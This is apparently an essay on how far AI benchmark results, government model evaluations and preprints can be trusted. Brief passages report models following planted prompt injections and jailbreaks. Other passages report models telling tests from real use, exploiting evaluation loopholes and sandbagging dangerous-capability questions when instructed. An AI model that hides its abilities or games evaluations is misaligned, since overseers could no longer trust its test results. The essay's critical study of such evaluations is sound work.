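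On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On the range, it got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI explains more directly than most assessors why one test should count for less than another. It calls the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and it adds that a model may get stuck on a range because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep track of a long plan.

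AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months behind the frontier for both open models understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the cyber range. DeepSeek was more than seven months behind on that measure, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then.

### America's tests of Chinese models

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its best-known evaluation came out in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports on three DeepSeek models and four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. Its main findings were:

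- The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their work.
- That DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, against 8% for the American models.
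- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The cost finding depended on which models CAISI compared. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI paired DeepSeek's model with a smaller American one chosen to match its performance. That is a sensible way to compare costs, but it doesn't mean the leading American models were cheaper.

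CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it was about eight months behind. The scores below show where most of the difference came from:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% |
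| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |

DeepSeek's model is far behind on three tests and close or ahead on the other six. Two of those three are the only tests that CAISI describes as held-out, and CAISI built the third itself. DeepSeek's model may have benefited from training on public tests. Scores on the mathematics tests are also close to the maximum, which could hide a real gap.

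CAISI combines the scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 got 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time.

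The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject, which is a poor fit for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The number would lead readers to expect Opus 4.6 to beat it on mathematics as well as on hacking. The number also depends on CAISI's choice to weight its five subject areas equally, so a single abstract reasoning test can count for as much as three mathematics tests combined.

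### Did the choice of tests serve a policy?

One objection to CAISI's work is that it chose its tests to make American AI look good. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. When the 2025 results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also measured how often models repeated Chinese government propaganda, but it did not run a matching test for propaganda from any other government.

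In its DeepSeek V4 evaluation, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them by their results. This rules out the worst kind of selection. But one chart compares the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported with the CAISI benchmarks on which DeepSeek's model lags. CAISI chose that chart's contents by looking at the results, though it may have fixed the full set in advance. Readers have to go to the table to see the other scores.

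The way CAISI ran the tests is better evidence of fairness. It reproduced some of the developers' scores to check that it had set up the models properly. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used the instructions Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5–10% lower without them. CAISI has also published results that don't fit Lutnick's message. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2.

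AISI's work also supports CAISI's, since both bodies found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Their results aren't fully independent, because CAISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, a software tool that AISI developed, but the two bodies used mostly different tasks.

The policy seems to have influenced which models CAISI tests more than what it finds. Since the centre took the name CAISI in June 2025, all the evaluations of named models on NIST's news list have been of Chinese models, with American models included only as comparisons. Gizmodo has also reported doubts about whether CAISI can keep publishing its findings. An assessor can reasonably use CAISI's measurements while ignoring Lutnick's summary, but the lack of similar reports on American models isn't evidence that those models have fewer problems.

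Companies also use these findings. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's next model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, alongside their own tests, in which simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. CAISI's finding independently supports their view of the model's hacking ability, but the comparison with Claude's safeguards is Anthropic's own.

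### A joint test in one week

The two governments' bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. They published their results within a week of its release, before anyone could download it. CAISI (2026) calls the results preliminary and gives a wider confidence interval for Kimi K3's overall hacking score than for other models' scores, because Kimi K3's score comes from a single benchmark. In that benchmark, ExploitBench, models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

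On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems if somebody directs it and gives it a way into the network. With one success in ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 0.3% to 45%, so its reliability is almost unknown. But an official could quote this passage without being badly misled, because the testers put the "1 in 10" near the conclusion and list how the simulation differs from a real network. It has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its designers put there on purpose.

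The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's earlier report gave it 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. The testers don't explain the gap, which is nearly three times the margin. They may have changed the settings or the number of attempts, and the margin doesn't cover such changes.

### What the official guidance would exclude

NIST's January 2026 draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) gives evaluators voluntary guidance on choosing a benchmark that fits their purpose, running it, and reporting the results. An assessor who applied it strictly would reject any score reported without the instructions, tools and computing budget used to produce it, including many scores in company announcements. The draft doesn't cover experiments with human participants, such as AISI's virus-protocol study. NIST has since drafted separate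 practices for studies of how much AI helps people, and is taking comments until February 2027.

A companion document, AI 800-3, argues, in NIST's summary, that evaluators get more valid results when they explicitly adopt a statistical model. This is because a single score can be used to estimate how well a model does on the test itself or on a larger pool of similar tasks. In the imaginary hacking test with 50 programs, the standard error of about 7 points applies to the larger pool. If the model always breaks into the same 30 programs, there is almost no uncertainty about its score on the 50 themselves. Readers learn very little from an error bar unless the evaluator says which of the two estimates it applies to. AISI's explanation of its formula would meet this standard.

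European law sets few standards for benchmarks. Under the EU AI Act, companies have extra duties if their general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the European Commission must consider when it designates such a model. One criterion is benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. Others include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used in training, and the number of users. The annex doesn't define a good benchmark, so it doesn't exclude any for poor quality. A poor score also may not exempt a company from these duties, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

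The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is scientifically sound within the test, so a score a model got by memorising the answers would fail. External validity means the result carries over to conditions outside the test. A company couldn't use results from a test network without defenders as proof of what a model would do to a bank, unless it addressed the difference. Reproducibility means the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.

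AISI's secret tests could meet the last requirement if another trusted laboratory could repeat them, even though the public can't. The Code doesn't require signatories to publish everything either, because they report to the EU's AI Office. An international panel that reads only public documents would often have to trust that a result was reproducible.

### California's wider view of evidence

Test scores are only one kind of evidence in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025). A group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the mathematician Jennifer Tour Chayes wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, asked for expert advice. The group argues that policy can be evidence-based before anyone has observed the harm it is meant to prevent. Simulations, modelling, attempts to break a system's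 safeguards, and comparisons with earlier technologies can all count as evidence.

One of their examples is nuclear weapons. People can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. This shows that prediction can be good evidence, but the case is very favourable because physicists had a well-tested theory of how the bomb worked. Researchers have no comparable theory of when an AI system would escape human control. Theoretical arguments about that danger are worth considering, but probably with much less confidence.

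The comparison with tobacco is closer to the problem of testing AI. Cigarette companies had evidence that smoking was harmful and hid it from the public, which delayed regulation for decades. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes use such cases to argue for more disclosure by AI companies, independent testing, and protection for whistleblowers. Authors who argue from history can pick the cases where the warnings were right, so a fair comparison would also include technologies whose predicted harms never happened.

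The California report doesn't specify how much weight a simulation should get relative to an observed harm, or how many historical cases make a pattern. Its approach would count the British and American network tests as evidence about future attacks, whereas strictly requiring observed harm would exclude them. An assessor couldn't use the approach to decide how much to conclude from a model completing such an attack once in ten attempts.

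## What goes wrong when benchmarks multiply?

Researchers now publish benchmarks much faster than anyone can check them, so authors with quite different views of AI can all find scores that support them. The best current count comes from Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, who used a classifier and a language model to search the preprint server arXiv for papers that introduce or substantially update a test of language models. The search found 14,767 of them:

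| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 160 |
| 2023 | 861 |
| 2024 | 2,735 |
| 2025 | 5,277 |
| 2026, January to August | 5,734 |

The 2026 figure equals about 24 papers a day and is 75% higher than in the same months of 2025. Papers with cybersecurity tests tripled over that period, from 130 to 388.

Wang counted papers, not distinct benchmarks, and some of the papers only update an older test. The search could also have missed papers, although 99 of the 100 that Wang checked by hand belonged in the count. Nobody seems to have a good count of distinct benchmarks. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a 2022 inventory of 3,765 language and vision benchmarks. Only 51% of them had results from three or more dates, so even before the boom, researchers soon stopped reporting results on about half of these benchmarks.

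When every team uses its own tests, nobody can say which model is best. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 152 papers on AI models for satellite images and maps. The papers used about 400 benchmarks, and the three most popular made up only 10.6% of all evaluations. More than a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks but rates only seven as popular, and 137 have code repositories that their owners no longer maintain. It lists fewer new benchmarks for 2024 and 2025 than for 2023. Its compilers read this as a sign that the field is consolidating, but the drop could also be because the catalogue is slow to add recent work.

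### How soon they saturate

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 well-known text benchmarks and judged 29 of them to be highly saturated. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated. The share was 55% among those older than five years, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If an assessment relies on a two-year-old test, the odds that the test still separates the best models are not much better than even.

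The count of 29 depends heavily on one technical choice. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1 - s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

A benchmark counts as highly saturated when $S$ is at least 0.7, meaning the gap between top scores is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. The standard error is calculated as if a test with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$, to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results. On a 200-question test with top scores near 90%, a gap of up to 7 points therefore counts as high saturation. With the real number of questions, the limit would be about 2 points.

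Using the actual number would leave at most 29 saturated benchmarks. When Akhtar and colleagues tried it, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, though their order from least to most saturated changed little. An assessor can therefore trust the ranking, but should be careful with the claim that "nearly half" of the benchmarks are saturated.

### Differences that are only luck

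Suppose two models are equally good, and somebody compares them on 20 separate benchmarks, calling a difference significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The chance of at least one significant difference is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Half of these false alarms favour each model, so the chance of at least one apparent win for a particular model is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. Its developer could publish that result alone without inventing anything. Readers could correct for this by demanding significance at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but only if they knew about all 20 comparisons.

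The formula for the chance of a false alarm assumes that the comparisons are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which four models take the same test, making six pairs to compare. The formula gives a 26% chance of a false alarm, but a simulation gave about 19%, because the pairs have models in common.

Single comparisons are fragile too. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of

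$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{198}} \approx 2.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If another model scores 83%, its lead is 3 points, or six questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points, so the lead would have to reach nearly 8 points to be significant at the 5% level.

This calculation can be too pessimistic because both models answered the same questions. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help distinguish them. Suppose the leader alone got 16 questions right and its rival alone got 10. The standard error of the lead is then about 2.6 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But if the models differed on only six questions and the leader got all six right, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about 3% if the models were equally good. A 3-point lead may therefore reflect a real difference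 or just luck, and readers can't tell which without the question-by-question results.

Ranking many models adds its own bias. The top-ranked model is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky, so its score tends to be too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this "winner's curse" by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models on each set, and measuring how far the winner's score on the set exceeded its score on the whole benchmark.

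On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to that score. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks they examined, their estimate of luck's contribution ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

They also put 13 models in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified, because their plausible ranks overlap. This may somewhat overstate the uncertainty, since each random draw contained only about 270 tasks. Still, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) similarly concludes that close ranks among AI agents often don't justify naming a winner. An assessor could safely write that "several models solve just under 80% of these tasks", but not that one of them is the best programmer.

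### Choosing which scores to show

Developers can choose the tests, the competing models and the settings for both. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that a team usually chooses which models to compare with its own, and often re-runs them itself. The team could easily spend far more time tuning its own model than the others. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how providers can publish the benchmark results on which their models do well and withhold the weaker ones.

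A missing benchmark score alone doesn't prove that a developer is hiding something. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests that are close to saturation. They may have dropped these tests because the tests no longer tell strong models apart, or because of cost or marketing.

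Independent checks of published scores are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Many of the scores come from leaderboards, so that party is usually not the developer. Developers are the only source for about 15% of pairs on agent benchmarks and under 1% on safety benchmarks. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of them. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold does not account for the size of the test.

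The best-documented case of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and could choose to publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

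To see whether testing several versions of a model can raise its best score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations are less convincing because they put the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points in one place and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. They acknowledge that the first two authors and several others work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

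LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. It also wrote that any provider may submit as many private versions as the site has room for.

LMArena is right about the noise, but the noise is why companies benefit from private testing. The intervals were roughly 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between the two copies that had four models ranked between them. Opening private testing to everybody is fairer in principle, but it still favours companies that can afford to build 27 versions, and Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory using it. They recommend that the site publish every score,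 including those of private versions.

Assessors can also be selective without meaning to mislead. If a model has the same true score on 20 benchmarks, each with a standard error of 3 points, its best result will on average be between 5 and 6 points too high and its worst between 5 and 6 points too low. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore quote figures about 11 points apart. Real tests also differ in difficulty, so the gap can be far larger, as with the scores of 95% and 45% on two of the UN Panel's three tests.

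With more benchmarks to choose from, people can more easily pick scores that suit their case. An author worried about AI can cite a high score on a hacking test as a warning, while a developer presents a high programming score as an achievement. Assessors could guard against this by choosing their tests before looking at the results, as CAISI says it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither the 2026 Report nor the UN Panel's report describes such a rule for its chart of progress.

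### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

Averaging or comparing scores is useful only if the tests have construct validity. In the largest expert review of this problem, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. They narrowed these down by keyword, with a language model and then by hand, to 445 that introduce a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each one. They found that:

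- 78% of the papers define what the benchmark measures, but nearly half of those definitions are contested;
- 53% offer some evidence that the benchmark measures it;
- 43% of the benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks;
- 16% of the papers use error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The last figure is the most useful to an assessor because it is the easiest to check. Deciding whether a definition is "contested" takes more judgement, and when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. The review covers peer-reviewed benchmarks through 2024, before most of the current boom, so it doesn't show whether newer preprints are better or worse.

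A test built from convenient material can cover less than its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle harder arithmetic.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. It sorts the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial incentives, gaming and weak construct validity. The researchers started with well-cited critiques and followed the citations in both directions. This is a good way to find out what can go wrong, but it can't show how often it does, because they deliberately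 looked for critics.

A high score can mislead. An image model that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. The original score was correct, but it would have badly misled a hospital that needed to find untreated patients.

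*BetterBench*, a 2024 review of 24 prominent benchmarks, found that only four came with scripts for replicating their results. *Safetywashing*, also from 2024, showed that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their general ability, so a company could present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, have since tested more directly how benchmarks relate to each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and checked whether tests with the same label ranked the models in a similar order. Safety tests with the same label often did not. Among capability tests, two tests of "reasoning" often agreed no better with each other than with a test of "knowledge", so the different labels may not stand for different abilities.

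BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, and its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new model. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlates more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. A rising score may therefore mean only that the model has become better at reasoning.

Two safety tests can both be valid and still correlate weakly, because a term like "bias" covers many things and each test may measure a different one. An assessor who reads that a model "scored well on bias" therefore needs to know which test was used. If five capability tests correlate strongly because they largely measure the same thing, five rising scores are much weaker evidence of broad progress than they appear. Similarly, IPCC authors should give ten papers that analyse one dataset less weight than ten that analyse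 separate datasets.

Tests built with the same tools can also share flaws. Half of the papers in Wang's collection from the first eight months of 2026 described tests with some material written by AI models, and 40% used a language model to mark answers. Eriksson and colleagues and Bean and colleagues both worry about hidden flaws in how people build tests. Hundreds of tests could share such a flaw if the models that write the questions and mark the answers have the same blind spots as the models being tested. Wang raises this as a risk but doesn't show that it has happened.

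### Leaks, wrong answers and one language

Data contamination is hard to prove from outside, but comparing a model's results on older and newer questions can sometimes reveal it. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. Memorisation is by far the most natural explanation. Developers have been slow to help outsiders check for contamination. In an October 2024 study of 30 models, only nine came with any report of overlap between training data and test questions.

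A developer can raise a benchmark score without leaked questions by training on similar material. When Singh and colleagues increased Chatbot Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. An official who saw only the win rates could wrongly conclude that the model had improved as much in general.

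Wrong answer keys and broken tasks usually lower scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged 25.7% as having a major fault that makes the task unsolvable as written. For example, a model might be told to "sort the records" when the scoring script accepts only one particular order, which the instructions don't specify.

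The AI auditor also makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of agent tasks, it found two-thirds of the faults that the maintainers had separately decided to fix. When the researchers checked its findings on seven other tasks by hand, 73% were fully correct. If that rate held everywhere, closer to a fifth of all tasks would be correctly flagged as faulty, and any faulty tasks the auditor missed would add to that share. This is a rough estimate from very few tasks, but even half the reported rate would matter more than most gaps between leading models. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by almost 10% and changed the models' ranking.

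The rate was 13% for mathematics and 42% for safety, the highest of the nine fields. Safety questions often lack a single right answer, so benchmark makers rely on elaborate marking schemes or on another model to judge the answers. Part of the 42% may reflect disagreement about what a good answer is, but safety assessments still depend on the benchmarks with the least reliable marking.

Errors in a test's answer key also make high scores harder to interpret. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly should score about 95%. A higher score might be a bad sign, because the model could have memorised the wrong answers.

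Most benchmarks are in English. The share is 82.5% in Wang's collection for papers from January to August 2026, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* classes 165 of its 195 safety tests as English-only. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may not refuse them in Swahili, so a finding that "models refuse most harmful requests" usually needs the words "in English". Adding more tests won't correct this if four out of five new ones have the same limitation.

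Averaging many tests shrinks random errors, but it wouldn't shrink the error caused by a model that recognised every test and changed its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A model might behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, or do worse than it could in a test of its hacking skill. Either would make it seem safer than it is. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform. The models did worse on questions about dangerous abilities but kept up their scores on harmless ones. The experiment shows that models can do this when instructed, but not that they do it unprompted.

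### Private tests, combined indices and retirement

Keeping questions secret is the most direct way to address contamination, but it does not reduce the effect of luck. Xu and colleagues note that the winner's curse is just as much a problem on private tests. Akhtar and colleagues did not find that private tests saturate more slowly than public ones, but they had only four private tests to compare with 56 public ones, too few to rule out a benefit.

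Secrecy also makes wrong answers harder to find. The AI auditor could inspect tens of thousands of tasks because their makers had published them, but outsiders cannot check a hidden test this way. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the wider risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their process. As a compromise, a second organisation could audit the questions without publishing them.

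A combined index is less vulnerable to luck and selective quotation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's index. The method is much like the one behind CAISI's combined score, but it assigns a difficulty to each benchmark instead of each task. It lets researchers compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Pooling ten tests the size of GPQA Diamond, with 1,980 questions in total, would cut the standard error of an 80% score from 2.8 points to 0.9.

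The same work contains some evidence that developers are not enormously inflating their published scores. Its researchers compared nine benchmarks on which a leading company had published a score with ten on which none had, and found no statistically significant sign that models did better than expected on the first group. The comparison would probably have detected very large inflation, but with so few benchmarks it could easily have missed a moderate effect. CAISI's private tests of Chinese models do show gaps of the kind one would expect from tuning.

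An index can't remove an error that most of its tests share, such as the bias towards English. It also works only if its tests measure roughly the same thing, which Desai and colleagues' results suggest is a fair assumption for capabilities but a poor one for safety. A safety index could average several unrelated qualities into a number that doesn't measure any of them.

Retiring old benchmarks removes tests that no longer distinguish the best models from one another. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally because its scoring is unreliable. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide when they design a test what conditions should lead to its retirement. But a replacement may have wrong answers of its own, which users will need time to find, and each change gives developers another chance to drop a test that no longer makes their models look good.

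Retiring benchmarks also makes models harder to compare. Indian developers report their best results on MMLU and MATH-500, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores on either, so readers can't compare those results across the models. Assessors who want to describe progress over several years have the same problem, because they need at least one benchmark with scores for both old and new models. An independent evaluator could keep running a few retired benchmarks on each new model and publish the results with a warning that the top scores no longer mean much.

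## How far can reports rely on preprints and company documents?

Assessors can rely on a preprint roughly to the extent that others can check it. They can rely quite heavily on most benchmark results, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. They can hardly rely at all on a study whose data only its author has seen, and in 2025 such a study misled both the European Central Bank and a research office of the US Congress. Company documents are often harder to check than preprints, and the company usually has an interest in the result, but much of the information in them is available nowhere else.

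### How many sources are preprints?

The best recent count comes from the United States, where federal agencies normally invite public comments before they adopt a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They left out mass mailings and anything shorter than two pages, and used a language model to find the sources in each comment. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to papers that had not passed peer review when the comment was submitted. These counts are approximate because the language model made some mistakes.

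Tran and colleagues found that 401 of the 921 distinct preprints (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Many of the other 520 are recent, and some authors never submit their work anywhere, so a preprint that remains unpublished has not necessarily failed review. The researchers compare their figure with a rate of up to 66% for computer science preprints generally, and think the delay before publication explains the gap. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) reports a median of 30 references for published preprints, against 23 for unpublished ones, but the number of references is a poor basis for judging a paper.

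People who comment on regulations are mostly advocates, so the 41.9% describes what regulators receive. Assessors choose their own sources, and in the 2026 Report they seem to have chosen even more preprints. Of the first 154 references in Bengio and colleagues' list, 77 (50%) are preprints, 40 are journal articles, conference papers or books, and the other 37 are mostly company and institute documents. Counting only preprints and published works, which is closer to Tran and colleagues' method, raises the share of preprints to 66%.

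This estimate is rough because the first 154 references belong to the early chapters, and the later chapters on risks may draw on different kinds of literature. The list also gives the version the writers cited, even where a reviewed version exists. They cite one audit of the licences on AI training data twice, as a preprint (reference 57) and as an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (reference 104).

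Other figures on preprints are easy to misread. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, found that about 38% of 6,252 American articles on AI policy cited at least one preprint. An article with one preprint among eighty references counts, so this percentage isn't comparable with the 41.9%. The study
selected articles by searching for "AI" and "policy". In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that a system uses to choose its actions, so the search probably caught some technical papers unrelated to government.

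### What would peer review add?

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has tested its own reviewers twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them (26%). If each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers at random, roughly the real acceptance rate, they would have disagreed about

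$$2 \times 0.225 \times 0.775 \approx 35\%.$$

One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, which was better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

These results are less of a problem for assessors than for authors. Reviewers at a conference with limited space judge whether a paper is interesting as well as whether it is correct, so two committees can disagree about a paper that both think is correct. Cortes and Lawrence later followed up the 2014 papers and concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers, which is mainly what an assessor needs, but bad at recognising good ones. Reviewers still accept many papers with weak statistics. Only 16% of the conference papers that Bean and colleagues examined used error estimates or statistical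 tests to compare models.

Comparing preprints with their published versions is another way to find out what review adds. Liam Brierley and colleagues did this for biomedical papers from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the papers about Covid-19 and 7.2% of the others, and most of the changes were matters of degree. AI researchers also work in a hurry, so the higher figure may be the better guide to AI preprints. But such a comparison can include only preprints that journals went on to publish. It leaves out papers that reviewers rejected because of a fatal error, and catching those may be the most useful thing reviewers do.

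Peer review also takes between six months and two years, according to research that Suh and colleagues cite. At the seven-month doubling time in the 2026 Report, a time horizon published after two years of review would be too low for the newest models by a factor of about 11. An assessor who insisted on peer review would usually get somewhat more reliable descriptions, but of models that are no longer in use.

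In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting surveys and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators were receiving hundreds of surveys a month, partly because language models had made them easy to write, and thought most were little more than annotated bibliographies. At least six of the 77 preprints in the 2026 Report sample have "survey" in their titles and would now need to pass peer review before arXiv accepted them.

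The restriction covers surveys and position papers but not ordinary research papers, so a team can still post a new benchmark without review. Assessors can probably do without the surveys, since they are supposed to read the underlying studies anyway. Losing quick access to position papers could matter more, because researchers often use them to make arguments about future risks.

### The study that MIT disowned

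In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that a large American company had given an AI tool for designing materials to more than a thousand of its scientists, some earlier than others, and that those with early access discovered 44% more new materials. He also reported that the scientists who were already best at choosing which ideas to test gained the most, and that the less productive ones became less satisfied with their jobs.

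Toner-Rodgers's preprint was impressive and addressed a question that many people wanted answered. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize and later became a senior adviser to the 2026 Report, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it. Toner-Rodgers submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. According to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector, he said on his website that a top journal had asked him to revise and resubmit it. If that was true, referees had read the paper and had not rejected it.

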